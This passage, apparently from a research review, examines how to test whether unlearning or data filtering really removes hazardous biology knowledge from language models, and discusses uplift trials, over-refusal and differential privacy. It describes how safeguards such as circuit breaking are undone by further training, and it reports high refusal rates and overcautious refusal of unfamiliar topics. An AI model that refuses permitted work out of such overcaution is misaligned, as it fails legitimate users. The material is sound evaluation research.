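Filtering gives a clearer case of missing knowledge, because the model never trains on the removed documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and, for the others, removed documents related to the biology part of WMDP.

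The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary, about 8 to 9 percent of all documents. The weak filter worked the same way for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were restored. Neither filter noticeably harmed general abilities. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1 percent on four general tests, the strongly filtered one 55.5 percent and the weakly filtered one 57.9 percent.

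O'Brien and colleagues did not trust the standard WMDP questions to measure what these models knew. Always choosing the longest answer option gives a score of 46 percent on the biology questions. Three larger models that saw only the answer options scored between 50 and 55 percent.

They therefore made two new sets from the 1,273 biology questions:

- For the shortcut-resistant set, they removed the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the options alone. This left 868.
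- For the cloze set, they removed 197 questions that make sense only with a list of options, which left 1,076. The model sees the question without the options, and the tester scores each possible answer separately, adjusting for its length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25 percent in every column.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 shortcut-resistant questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
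|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures for the shortcut-resistant set, by up to 0.7 points.

The filtered models still got about half of the guessable questions right, so part of a standard WMDP score reflects skill at choosing between options. On the shortcut-resistant questions, they scored about 9 points above chance, too large a margin to be luck across 868 questions. On the cloze questions, neither model did measurably better than guessing.

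Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on shortcut-resistant multiple choice, and nearly all of it on the cloze test. The remaining multiple-choice advantage may come from general biology, which helps a model reject wrong options, or from relevant text that the filters missed. Unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples, both improved by about 2 points and the gap remained.

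A low cloze score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on far more text, got 64.6 percent on the shortcut-resistant questions but only 46.3 percent on the cloze ones. Gemma 3 4B beat the unfiltered model by 9 points on the shortcut-resistant questions, but the two were level on the cloze test. The models may know some of these facts in different wording than the cloze test uses.

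This cloze test doesn't measure recall either, because the tester supplies every answer the model scores. It only removes the help a model gets from seeing the options side by side.

### The format changes the ranking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of suppression that adjusts a trained model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations while ordinary text produces much the same activations as before. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, and filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more. The method that did better on one test was therefore not the one that did better on the other.

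A likely reason is that the two methods affect guessing differently. A filtered model can still apply general biology to the four options. Circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes the question, so it may also prevent an educated guess. If so, circuit breaking gets the lower multiple-choice score because it disrupts guessing as well as memory, not because it leaves less knowledge in the model.

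The format does not always matter this much. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on choosing suitable software for biological tasks. Many scored about 80 percent whether they chose from options or wrote their own answers, although all seven did worse when the questions described a realistic scenario. But the models could browse the web, so the results don't show what they remembered.

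### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and gave them to the models with and without the summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, which shows that they could still read and use facts they lacked.

Putting the answer in the prompt tests reading rather than memory, but it helps to interpret failures on other tests. Models with circuit breaking often failed even then. Missing knowledge cannot explain those failures, because the prompt supplied the answer. Something in the models was interfering with their use of it, and could also have caused their low scores on the ordinary questions.

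Combining filtering with circuit breaking made models more resistant to several attempts to get around the safeguards, including supplying the relevant text. No combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied text. What a model can do in practice therefore depends on its memory and on any text it can get from a search engine or a user's documents.

### Relearning as a third measure of memory

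Memory can show itself without either recognition or recall. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart and later learned them again. Relearning a list usually took him less time than learning it had at first, even if he could no longer recite it. He called the difference savings:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

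If a list took 20 minutes to learn the first time and 12 minutes the second, the savings were 40 percent. He must have retained something of the list, even though he could not recall it.

Researchers can apply the same idea to a model that has gone through unlearning. They train it briefly on some of the material and measure how quickly its score recovers. Any model improves with training, so they need to compare it with one that never had the material:

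excess gain = (gain of the unlearned model) − (gain of a model that never had the material)

A large excess gain suggests that unlearning suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

Hu and colleagues ran such a test with harmless material. They took models that had unlearned 400 question–answer pairs about invented authors and briefly retrained them on 40 of the pairs. The score was the average probability that a model gave to the correct answers. It rose by 0.05 in a model that had never seen the pairs before, compared with 0.15 in a model unlearned with SHRED, 0.47 with NPO and 0.67 with RMU. NPO and RMU had brought the score close to zero before the retraining, so the knowledge would have looked absent if the models had been tested then.

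The 40 pairs are a tenth of the 400, so if the score averages over all 400, learning those 40 perfectly could raise it by at most 0.1. The much larger gains for NPO and RMU would then have to include answers that were not in the new training text. The model could not have learned these invented details from the other authors' pairs, so it must have retained them. Even SHRED had an excess gain of 0.10, which suggests that it also left some of the knowledge in the model.

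This is clear evidence of suppression, but in a case that was easy to test. The model was small and had memorised the invented authors very thoroughly. Hazardous knowledge in a large model comes from many documents, and there is seldom an otherwise identical model that never saw them to compare it with.

### Absent or suppressed?

In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data still scored low on the biology questions after 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of related text. By comparison, earlier work had found that further training could undo the suppression of knowledge within several hundred updates or fewer.

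The contrast was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking rapidly stopped working. Such articles could hardly have taught the models specialised virology, so the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed must already have been in the weights, available in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense but not accessible.

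*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found the same difference between filtering and RMU, and reports that it grows with model size. After RMU, loss on the removed subject fell steeply almost as soon as further training began, whereas filtered models improved gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on data with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to recover as RMU models did. Models trained on data with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the filter.

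Filtering also does not guarantee that knowledge is absent. *DETER* (2026) points out that a filter only estimates which documents teach a subject. A model may learn the same facts from documents the filter kept, or infer some of them from related knowledge.

The amount of training needed is also an imperfect measure of what a model held before. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and it is less than a thousandth of their models' original training data. A model already trained on general biology can learn a specialised branch fairly quickly. Quick learning is therefore evidence of suppression only if it is quicker than in a comparable model that was never trained on the material.

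Slow learning is equally hard to interpret. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the argument mathematically. Let H be a sample of harmful text and θ the weights of a model trained only on safe text that was drawn independently of H. Then

I(H; θ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. The weights therefore contain no information about that particular sample. But they may still contain general knowledge that helps with the same tasks, and the equation does not determine how fast the model would learn from H.

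In an experiment in the same paper, a change to a model's weights altered how quickly it learned without altering its outputs. After this change, a model trained on unfiltered data learned the material more slowly than one trained on filtered data. Slow relearning alone therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

The main result in *DETER* supports this. Combining filtering with suppression during the initial training more than doubled the paper's measure of how hard the knowledge was to acquire later, compared with either filtering alone or RMU, at every model size. If the filter had kept out everything relevant, the added suppression must have made the model slower to learn the subject for the first time. If the filter had missed some of it, the suppression may also have prevented the model from learning what got through. How fast the model learns the subject later doesn't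 by itself show which happened.

### Filtering in protein models

Filtering had different results in protein models, which train on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins was larger in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size.

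The filtered models regained almost all of their lost performance when the researchers trained them on the removed data. This took only modest computation, although larger models needed more. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering was moderately effective but not durable.

In this case, the filtered models first trained on the removed proteins during the later training, so the recovery may be first-time learning and isn't evidence that they had kept the knowledge. Recovery after training on unrelated text would rule out first-time learning. Even before the later training, the filtered models held some knowledge relevant to viral proteins, because some of what a model learns from other proteins applies to them too.

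These models predict parts of sequences and properties of proteins, so their results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot can recall a fact. The results do show that a safeguard can remove knowledge and still be easy to reverse, so a safeguard's durability is a separate question from how much the model knows.

### Three tests of the same text

A fair test of unlearning has to measure more than one kind of memory. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, did this with news articles and the Harry Potter books. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on texts to be forgotten and texts to be kept, and then applied eight unlearning methods. For comparison, they trained another copy of each original model only on the texts to be kept. They measured:

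- Verbatim recall. The model continues the opening of a passage, and the score measures how far its wording overlaps with the original.
- Factual recall. The model answers questions about the text, and the score measures the overlap with the correct answers.
- Membership. A membership test, based on the least probable tokens in each text, tries to separate the forgotten texts from texts the model never saw.

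The membership score compares the test's AUC for the unlearned model with its AUC for the retrained one:

leak = (AUC after unlearning − AUC after retraining) / AUC after retraining

Here an AUC near 0 means that the forgotten texts are almost always easier for the model to predict than unseen ones, and an AUC near 1 means that they are almost always harder. Either extreme lets an observer tell the forgotten texts from unseen ones. A perfect method would have a leak of zero.

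The table shows some of the results, with the leak as a percentage. The last column shows factual recall of the texts the model was supposed to keep.

| Texts and model | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Leak | Recall of kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| News, gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
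| News, NPO plus training on kept texts | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Books, Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

The retrained models score above zero on recall because some words overlap by chance and a model can guess some answers. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the texts it should forget less probable, scored zero on the news articles, but it also scored zero on the facts the model should have kept. Gradient ascent had broken the model, so its small leak is not evidence of successful forgetting.

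NPO makes the texts less probable in a more restrained way. Combined with training on the kept texts, it nearly eliminated verbatim recall of the news articles, but the model still had about 70 percent of its advantage over the retrained model in factual recall. Its leak of 105.8 percent corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, compared with 0.47 for the retrained model. The articles had become so improbable that a membership test could identify them almost as easily as before, which means such a test can detect forgetting as well as memory.

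The split between wording and facts is even clearer with the method called Who's Harry Potter, which lowers the probability of words that extra training on the books would make more likely. Verbatim recall of the books fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3, while factual recall hardly changed. A test of verbatim recall alone would have suggested that the model had almost forgotten the books.

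Newer methods come closer to the retrained models but don't match them on every measure. SHRED lowered factual recall of the books to 23.7, slightly below the retrained model's 28.9. The leak was still −37.9, about two thirds of the original −57.5, so the model no longer answered the questions well but the books remained recognisable. On the news articles, verbatim recall almost exactly matched the retrained model's and the leak was only −12.2, but recall of the kept facts dropped from 55.2 to 38.9.

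*GROM* (2026) reports that several methods still reach zero recall of the books only by destroying other knowledge. In its tests, recall of the facts meant to be kept fell to 0.00 with gradient ascent and 0.13 with a related method, but was 65.56 with GROM. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines measures of memorisation, privacy and general usefulness in one framework, which makes such trade-offs easier to see.

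It is less clear what score a model should get if it lacks the knowledge being tested. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) states that, in theory, such a model should give right and wrong answers nearly equal probabilities. That holds only if nothing else it has learned favours the right answer. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored above chance on multiple-choice questions, and the retrained models in MUSE correctly answered some questions about articles left out of their training data. The score of a comparable model trained without the material is therefore a better standard than zero or random guessing.

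### What "the model does not know this" can mean

The same claim of ignorance means something different after each test.

| Result | What "the model does not know this" can mean | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score near chance | The model does not pick out the right answer when it sees the options | Unlearning may have suppressed the knowledge or disrupted reasoning about the subject |
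| Cloze score near chance | The model does not favour the right answer in the wording given | It may know the fact in other words |
| Failure to write the passage | The model does not recall the wording from that prompt | It may know the facts or respond differently to the passage |
| Failure to answer an open question | The model does not recall the fact from that question | It may recognise the answer or recall it in another context |
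| Success only with the source text in the prompt | The model does not recall the fact unaided, but can use it | The fact may be absent, or stored and inaccessible |
| Failure even with the answer in the prompt | The model does not use the information | The knowledge may be intact behind a safeguard |
| Recovery after training on unrelated text | The knowledge was suppressed, so the claim is wrong about what the model stores | Other parts of the knowledge may really be missing |
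| Relearning no faster than a comparable model without the material | The knowledge may really be absent | The unlearned model may simply learn more slowly |
| Membership test at chance | The test finds no sign that the model trained on this text | The model may know the same facts from other texts |

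## Which kind of memory matters for misuse?

Recall may matter most for misuse, because a person who knows little cannot list the possible answers for a model to choose from. Recognition may matter too, because someone who knows part of a subject could ask a model to judge their ideas. Possibly neither is decisive, because a model can reason from general knowledge or read documents the user supplies, and because laboratory work takes practical skill.

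Studies of people are relevant to all three arguments, although none was designed to separate the kinds of memory. They suggest that a model that can only recognise answers is of little use to a novice but more useful to someone with training.

### Does a novice need a model that can recall?

A multiple-choice test includes the right answer among its options, but a novice with a real problem has no such list. If a model could only recognise the right answer, the novice would not have that answer to show it. On this view, a high score on a test like WMDP overstates the risk from a model that cannot also produce the answers.

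This argument has a weak point, because the model can sometimes supply the candidate answers itself. Gekhman and colleagues found that models list possible answers while thinking. A novice then doesn't need to suggest any, if the model sometimes produces the right answer and can recognise it. As with searching for memorised text, this works best when the possible answers are short and few.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with access to models on every other task. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without models. Everyone could search the internet. Those with models could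 use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87).

The tests had different formats, which allows a rough comparison.

| Test | Format | Internet only | With models |
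|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Select every correct statement | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Select every correct statement | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Long coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | Long multi-step task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The first two tests supplied the statements, so participants and models only had to recognise the correct ones. In the coding task, they had to produce a solution, and the gain was about as large. Scale Labs, which ran the study with academic partners and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also reports that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. Models therefore seem to help with production as well as recognition. But the comparison is imperfect because different people did the two kinds of task, the tasks covered different subjects,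 and no question appeared in both formats.

Novices were also poor judges of what the models told them. On LAB-Bench, a broad multiple-choice test of biology research, models working alone scored 60.5 percent, while novices using models scored 42.2 percent. On a molecular biology test, the figures were 49.2 and 25.3 percent. The novices must often have failed to ask for the right answer or to accept it. About 83 percent of those with models tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Even when novices were completely confident, they were right only about 45 percent of the time.

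One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. However, a few participants had found questions from this test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. In all the tests, the groups were small and participants knew whether they had access to models. Some participants also had experience testing models, so ordinary novices might gain less.

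### Who could use a model that only recognises?

A graduate student might think of four reasons why an experiment failed but be unable to tell which is right. A model that reliably picked the right one could save the student weeks of work, even if it would never have thought of that reason itself. A multiple-choice test therefore measures an ability that would be useful to this student.

Models are good at some judgements of this kind. The answers in VCT represent the agreed view of a few virologists. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* notes that leading models are surprisingly good at identifying that view, while individual experts are worse at it than expected. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts with internet access scored 22.2 percent on VCT, less than novices with models, though having only 15 to 30 minutes per question may have lowered the experts'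 scores. On the molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5 percent, more than the novices.

Another result fits the case for recognition. An automated analysis of participants' responses found that major error correction was 37 percentage points more common with models, while independent research and explanation were not measurably more common. Catching mistakes may therefore explain more of the gain than supplying information does. However, the 37-point estimate has an uncertainty range of 6 to 67 points, and only 12 percent of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help.

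Choosing between ideas seems to be harder for models than identifying what they are looking at. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) contains 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) received the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and then had to commit to a next step. The researchers graded that step against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

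The best of five agents, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the criteria. Across all five, the agents met 47 percent of the criteria about what something was and 21 percent of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then retested five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer, and the model got all five right. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the knowledge was available but not accessible until the model had a better cue.

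This result is suggestive, but the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and each hinted task ran only once. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, also sells this kind of data. If the result holds up, it implies that someone with partial knowledge can get more out of a model than a novice, because they know which evidence to point to. Nobody has yet tested this on real users with partial knowledge.

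A model's judgement also matters more when mistakes are hard to detect. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a proposed solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A mathematician can let a model propose thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones automatically. Good judgement saves more time in a laboratory, but a bad judgement may go unnoticed for weeks. Even a skilled person would therefore need a model that is right most of the time, and recognition scores well above chance may not be enough.

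The argument for recognition is weakest for complete novices, who have few ideas to submit to a model and little basis for questioning its verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals. This safeguard would work best on people who cannot recognise the errors, such as novices, and worst on trained people, who may be more capable of causing harm. It would also mislead honest users.

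### Is practical skill the real limit?

If a user can give a model the relevant document, it may not matter what the model remembers. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about papers they had never seen when the prompt included a summary. The Long-Form Virology task gives similar evidence from human participants. All of them received a published paper central to the task, and access to models then gave them no advantage. Zhang and colleagues think the paper meant that participants had to read for information rather than search for it. However, the participants' instructions were missing a required section, and some models refused to help, so this single result is weak evidence. A novice working alone would also have to know which paper to look for.

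Laboratory skill is harder to put in a prompt. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading models (77). Participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

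Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. Among the individual tasks, cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit, with 68.8 percent succeeding with models and 55.3 percent without. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session.

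People with models also got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high for people with models, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These figures rule out a very large effect more convincingly than a modest one. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group would finish the core tasks. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was probably no large effect on the core tasks, but that models may have modestly improved performance on individual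 ones.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that a lack of hands-on skill is what stops novices, but the result does not prove it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used models more heavily did no better in cell culture.

But a later analysis suggests that bad advice was also a major obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the notebooks and conversations of the participants who had models. They looked at one task in which participants first planned on a computer, choosing suitable materials from a list. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main barrier.

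The notebooks showed that many people had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 of the 60 used the right materials, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Of those 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so their success rate was 41 percent rather than 21 percent. About half of the 60 had a plan that could not work, though some of them might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

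This failure is weak evidence about recall, since the participants had the full list of materials. They or the model had to work out which ones fitted together, and the models often got it wrong without the novices being able to tell. Hong and colleagues had suggested that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or to ask a useful follow-up question.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median human expert on all three computer-based tasks. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help with planning. It remains better evidence that practical work is difficult. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab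 experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that AI helps professional researchers less in the laboratory too.

Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would settle more than further argument would. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial also took four people more than a year.

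Even a large effect in such a trial would not translate directly into risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a repeat of the trial showing a fivefold benefit would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Which biology tests are informative?

Most public evidence about misuse still comes from question-and-answer tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the biology evaluations of eight AI companies. Tests with fixed questions and automatic grading made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP.

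Ho and Berg consider VCT by far the most informative. Its questions concern practical problems in virology and are meant to draw on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up through experience and find hard to put into words. LAB-Bench covers biology research in general and relies on published information. In one part, models must find errors inserted into public protocols, although a real user could look up the correct version. WMDP often resembles a science quiz, perhaps because its makers intended it mainly for research on unlearning.

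They argue that a low score is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because a test leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, but less so after unlearning, when a low score may only mean that the knowledge has been suppressed.

VCT and WMDP differ mainly in content. Both test recognition, although choosing every correct statement, as VCT requires, is more demanding than choosing one option out of four, as in WMDP. Ho and Berg are wary of inferring from either format that a model would help novices. Tests in which the model writes its own answer and an examiner grades it against set criteria come closer to measuring what a novice needs from a model, and SecureBio now uses these as well.

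Fixed-question tests also do not measure manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think some sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, and point out that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the evaluations neither show that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons nor rule it out. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions for Claude Opus 4.

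By June 2025, models were scoring close to the maximum on WMDP and LAB-Bench, so these tests can no longer separate the leading models. WMDP is still useful when researchers want to see a score fall, as in experiments on filtering and unlearning. On VCT, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent in 2025, better than 81 percent of expert virologists. In 2026, a pre-release model scored higher on VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested on it.

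Refusals now complicate such comparisons. On two related biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions, yet outscored the pre-release model once SecureBio corrected for refusals. Counting refusals as errors would have given low scores to two of the most knowledgeable models. WMDP's standard procedure avoids this problem.

Newer tests require more than choosing between statements. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests that use images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

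### Recognising hazardous content in order to refuse it

Recognition may be dangerous, but a model also needs it to refuse hazardous requests. A developer may therefore want a model that recognises hazardous material but cannot produce it.

Research on toxic text, such as insults and threats, suggests that the ability to recognize it is hard to separate from the ability to generate it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39 percent of one dataset. Models trained on heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples. The models best at identifying it were trained on data from the reverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic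 documents.

More recently, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a developer can keep a model's ability to recognise toxic text and then suppress its ability to produce it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an unmoderated forum, with the posts making up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. As that share rose, the models got steadily better at detecting toxic text, and at first their own writing also became more toxic.

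However, the models trained with some toxic text were easier to correct. The table shows average toxicity for one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
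| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering the model's activations worked best, probably because a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering disturbs less of everything else. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the benefit of including toxic data shrank when toxic posts exceeded 10 percent of the data. With ordinary training on example answers, including toxic data helped only slightly.

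If the same were true of hazardous biology, filtering it out would make models worse at refusing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute. Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap between the probes shrank as models grew.

The researchers then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. When whole medical documents were removed instead, the models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The paper does not fully explain why the filtering method made such a large difference.

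Toxicity and technical knowledge probably differ because of their vocabulary. Most toxic sentences are toxic because of how they combine ordinary words, so a model needs examples to learn to distinguish them from harmless ones. A specialised field has terms that rarely appear elsewhere, and a model that never trained on them can refuse because the terms are unfamiliar, much as Gemma 2 declines questions about unfamiliar names.

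That signal is crude. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Hazardous and harmless questions often belong to the same field and share its vocabulary, and in those cases the problem looks more like toxicity again. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar could refuse a medical student as well as an attacker. It might also miss a dangerous request phrased in plain words.

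A company that runs its own model can screen requests and answers with a separate classifier, which can be trained on hazardous text even if the main model is not. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights matters more for an openly released model, because users can run it without the classifier. In either case, recognising a hazardous request does not guarantee refusal. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants with access to models gave no indication that safeguards had made their work difficult.

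## Which kind of memory matters for privacy, copyright and test contamination?

In privacy, recognition alone can do harm when the secret is that a text was in the training data, which is often the case. In copyright, the courts have looked mainly at recall, meaning what a model can write. In tests of ability, a model may do better on questions that were in its training data even if it could not recite any of them.

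### What a patient has to lose

Suppose an HIV clinic trains a chatbot on its patients' notes. Anyone who can show that Anna's note was in the training data learns that she is a patient there, and so probably that she has HIV. Recognition is enough to cause this harm, because the chatbot doesn't have to repeat any of the note. If the chatbot tells a stranger which drugs Anna takes, the harm comes from recall. If a city's only hospital instead trains a model on all its patients' notes, showing that Anna's note was included reveals very little about her, but the contents of the note could reveal a great deal.

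Recognition can also reveal contents if there are few possible answers. In *Fragments to Facts*, Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of an outsider who knows from social media that someone has hypertension and wants to learn their other conditions. The researchers fine-tuned models on medical notes and tested whether the models' probabilities could confirm guesses about a patient. With Qwen2 7B, the test confirmed 9.5 percent of the conditions that were in a patient's note and 2 percent of those that were not. If one guess in ten were right, confirmation would raise the chance that a particular guess was right from 10 percent to about 35 percent. That is far from proof, but it might be enough for an insurer looking for a reason to refuse cover.

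A model can guess correctly about a patient without having retained anything from her record. For example, people with osteoarthritis may be more likely to smoke, so a model told that a patient has osteoarthritis could guess that she smokes. To find out whether the model used her record, one has to ask what it would have guessed if it had not been trained on that record.

### How differential privacy limits both kinds of memory

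Differential privacy makes that comparison part of a mathematical guarantee. It applies to a training procedure that includes some randomness, and it requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. For a procedure M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets how much one record may change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far any one record can move the weights in an update and then adding random noise to the update.

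The limit on recognition follows directly. Let S be all the trained models for which a membership test on Anna's note gives the verdict "seen". If D contains her note and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the test's detection rate and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, so

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ close to zero and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, no test can detect more than about 2.7 percent of the records used in training, even if the tester knows all the other records. The table gives the limit for other values of ε. The last column assumes a 50 percent chance, before the test, that the record was in the data.

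| ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest chance that a record called "seen" was used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

For recall, let S be the outcome that the model writes a certain passage from the note at least once in a given number of tries. With ε = 2, training on the note can raise the probability of S to at most 7.4 times what it would be without the note, plus δ. A model that had not trained on the note would almost never write an unusual 50-token passage from it, so even 7.4 times that probability is negligible.

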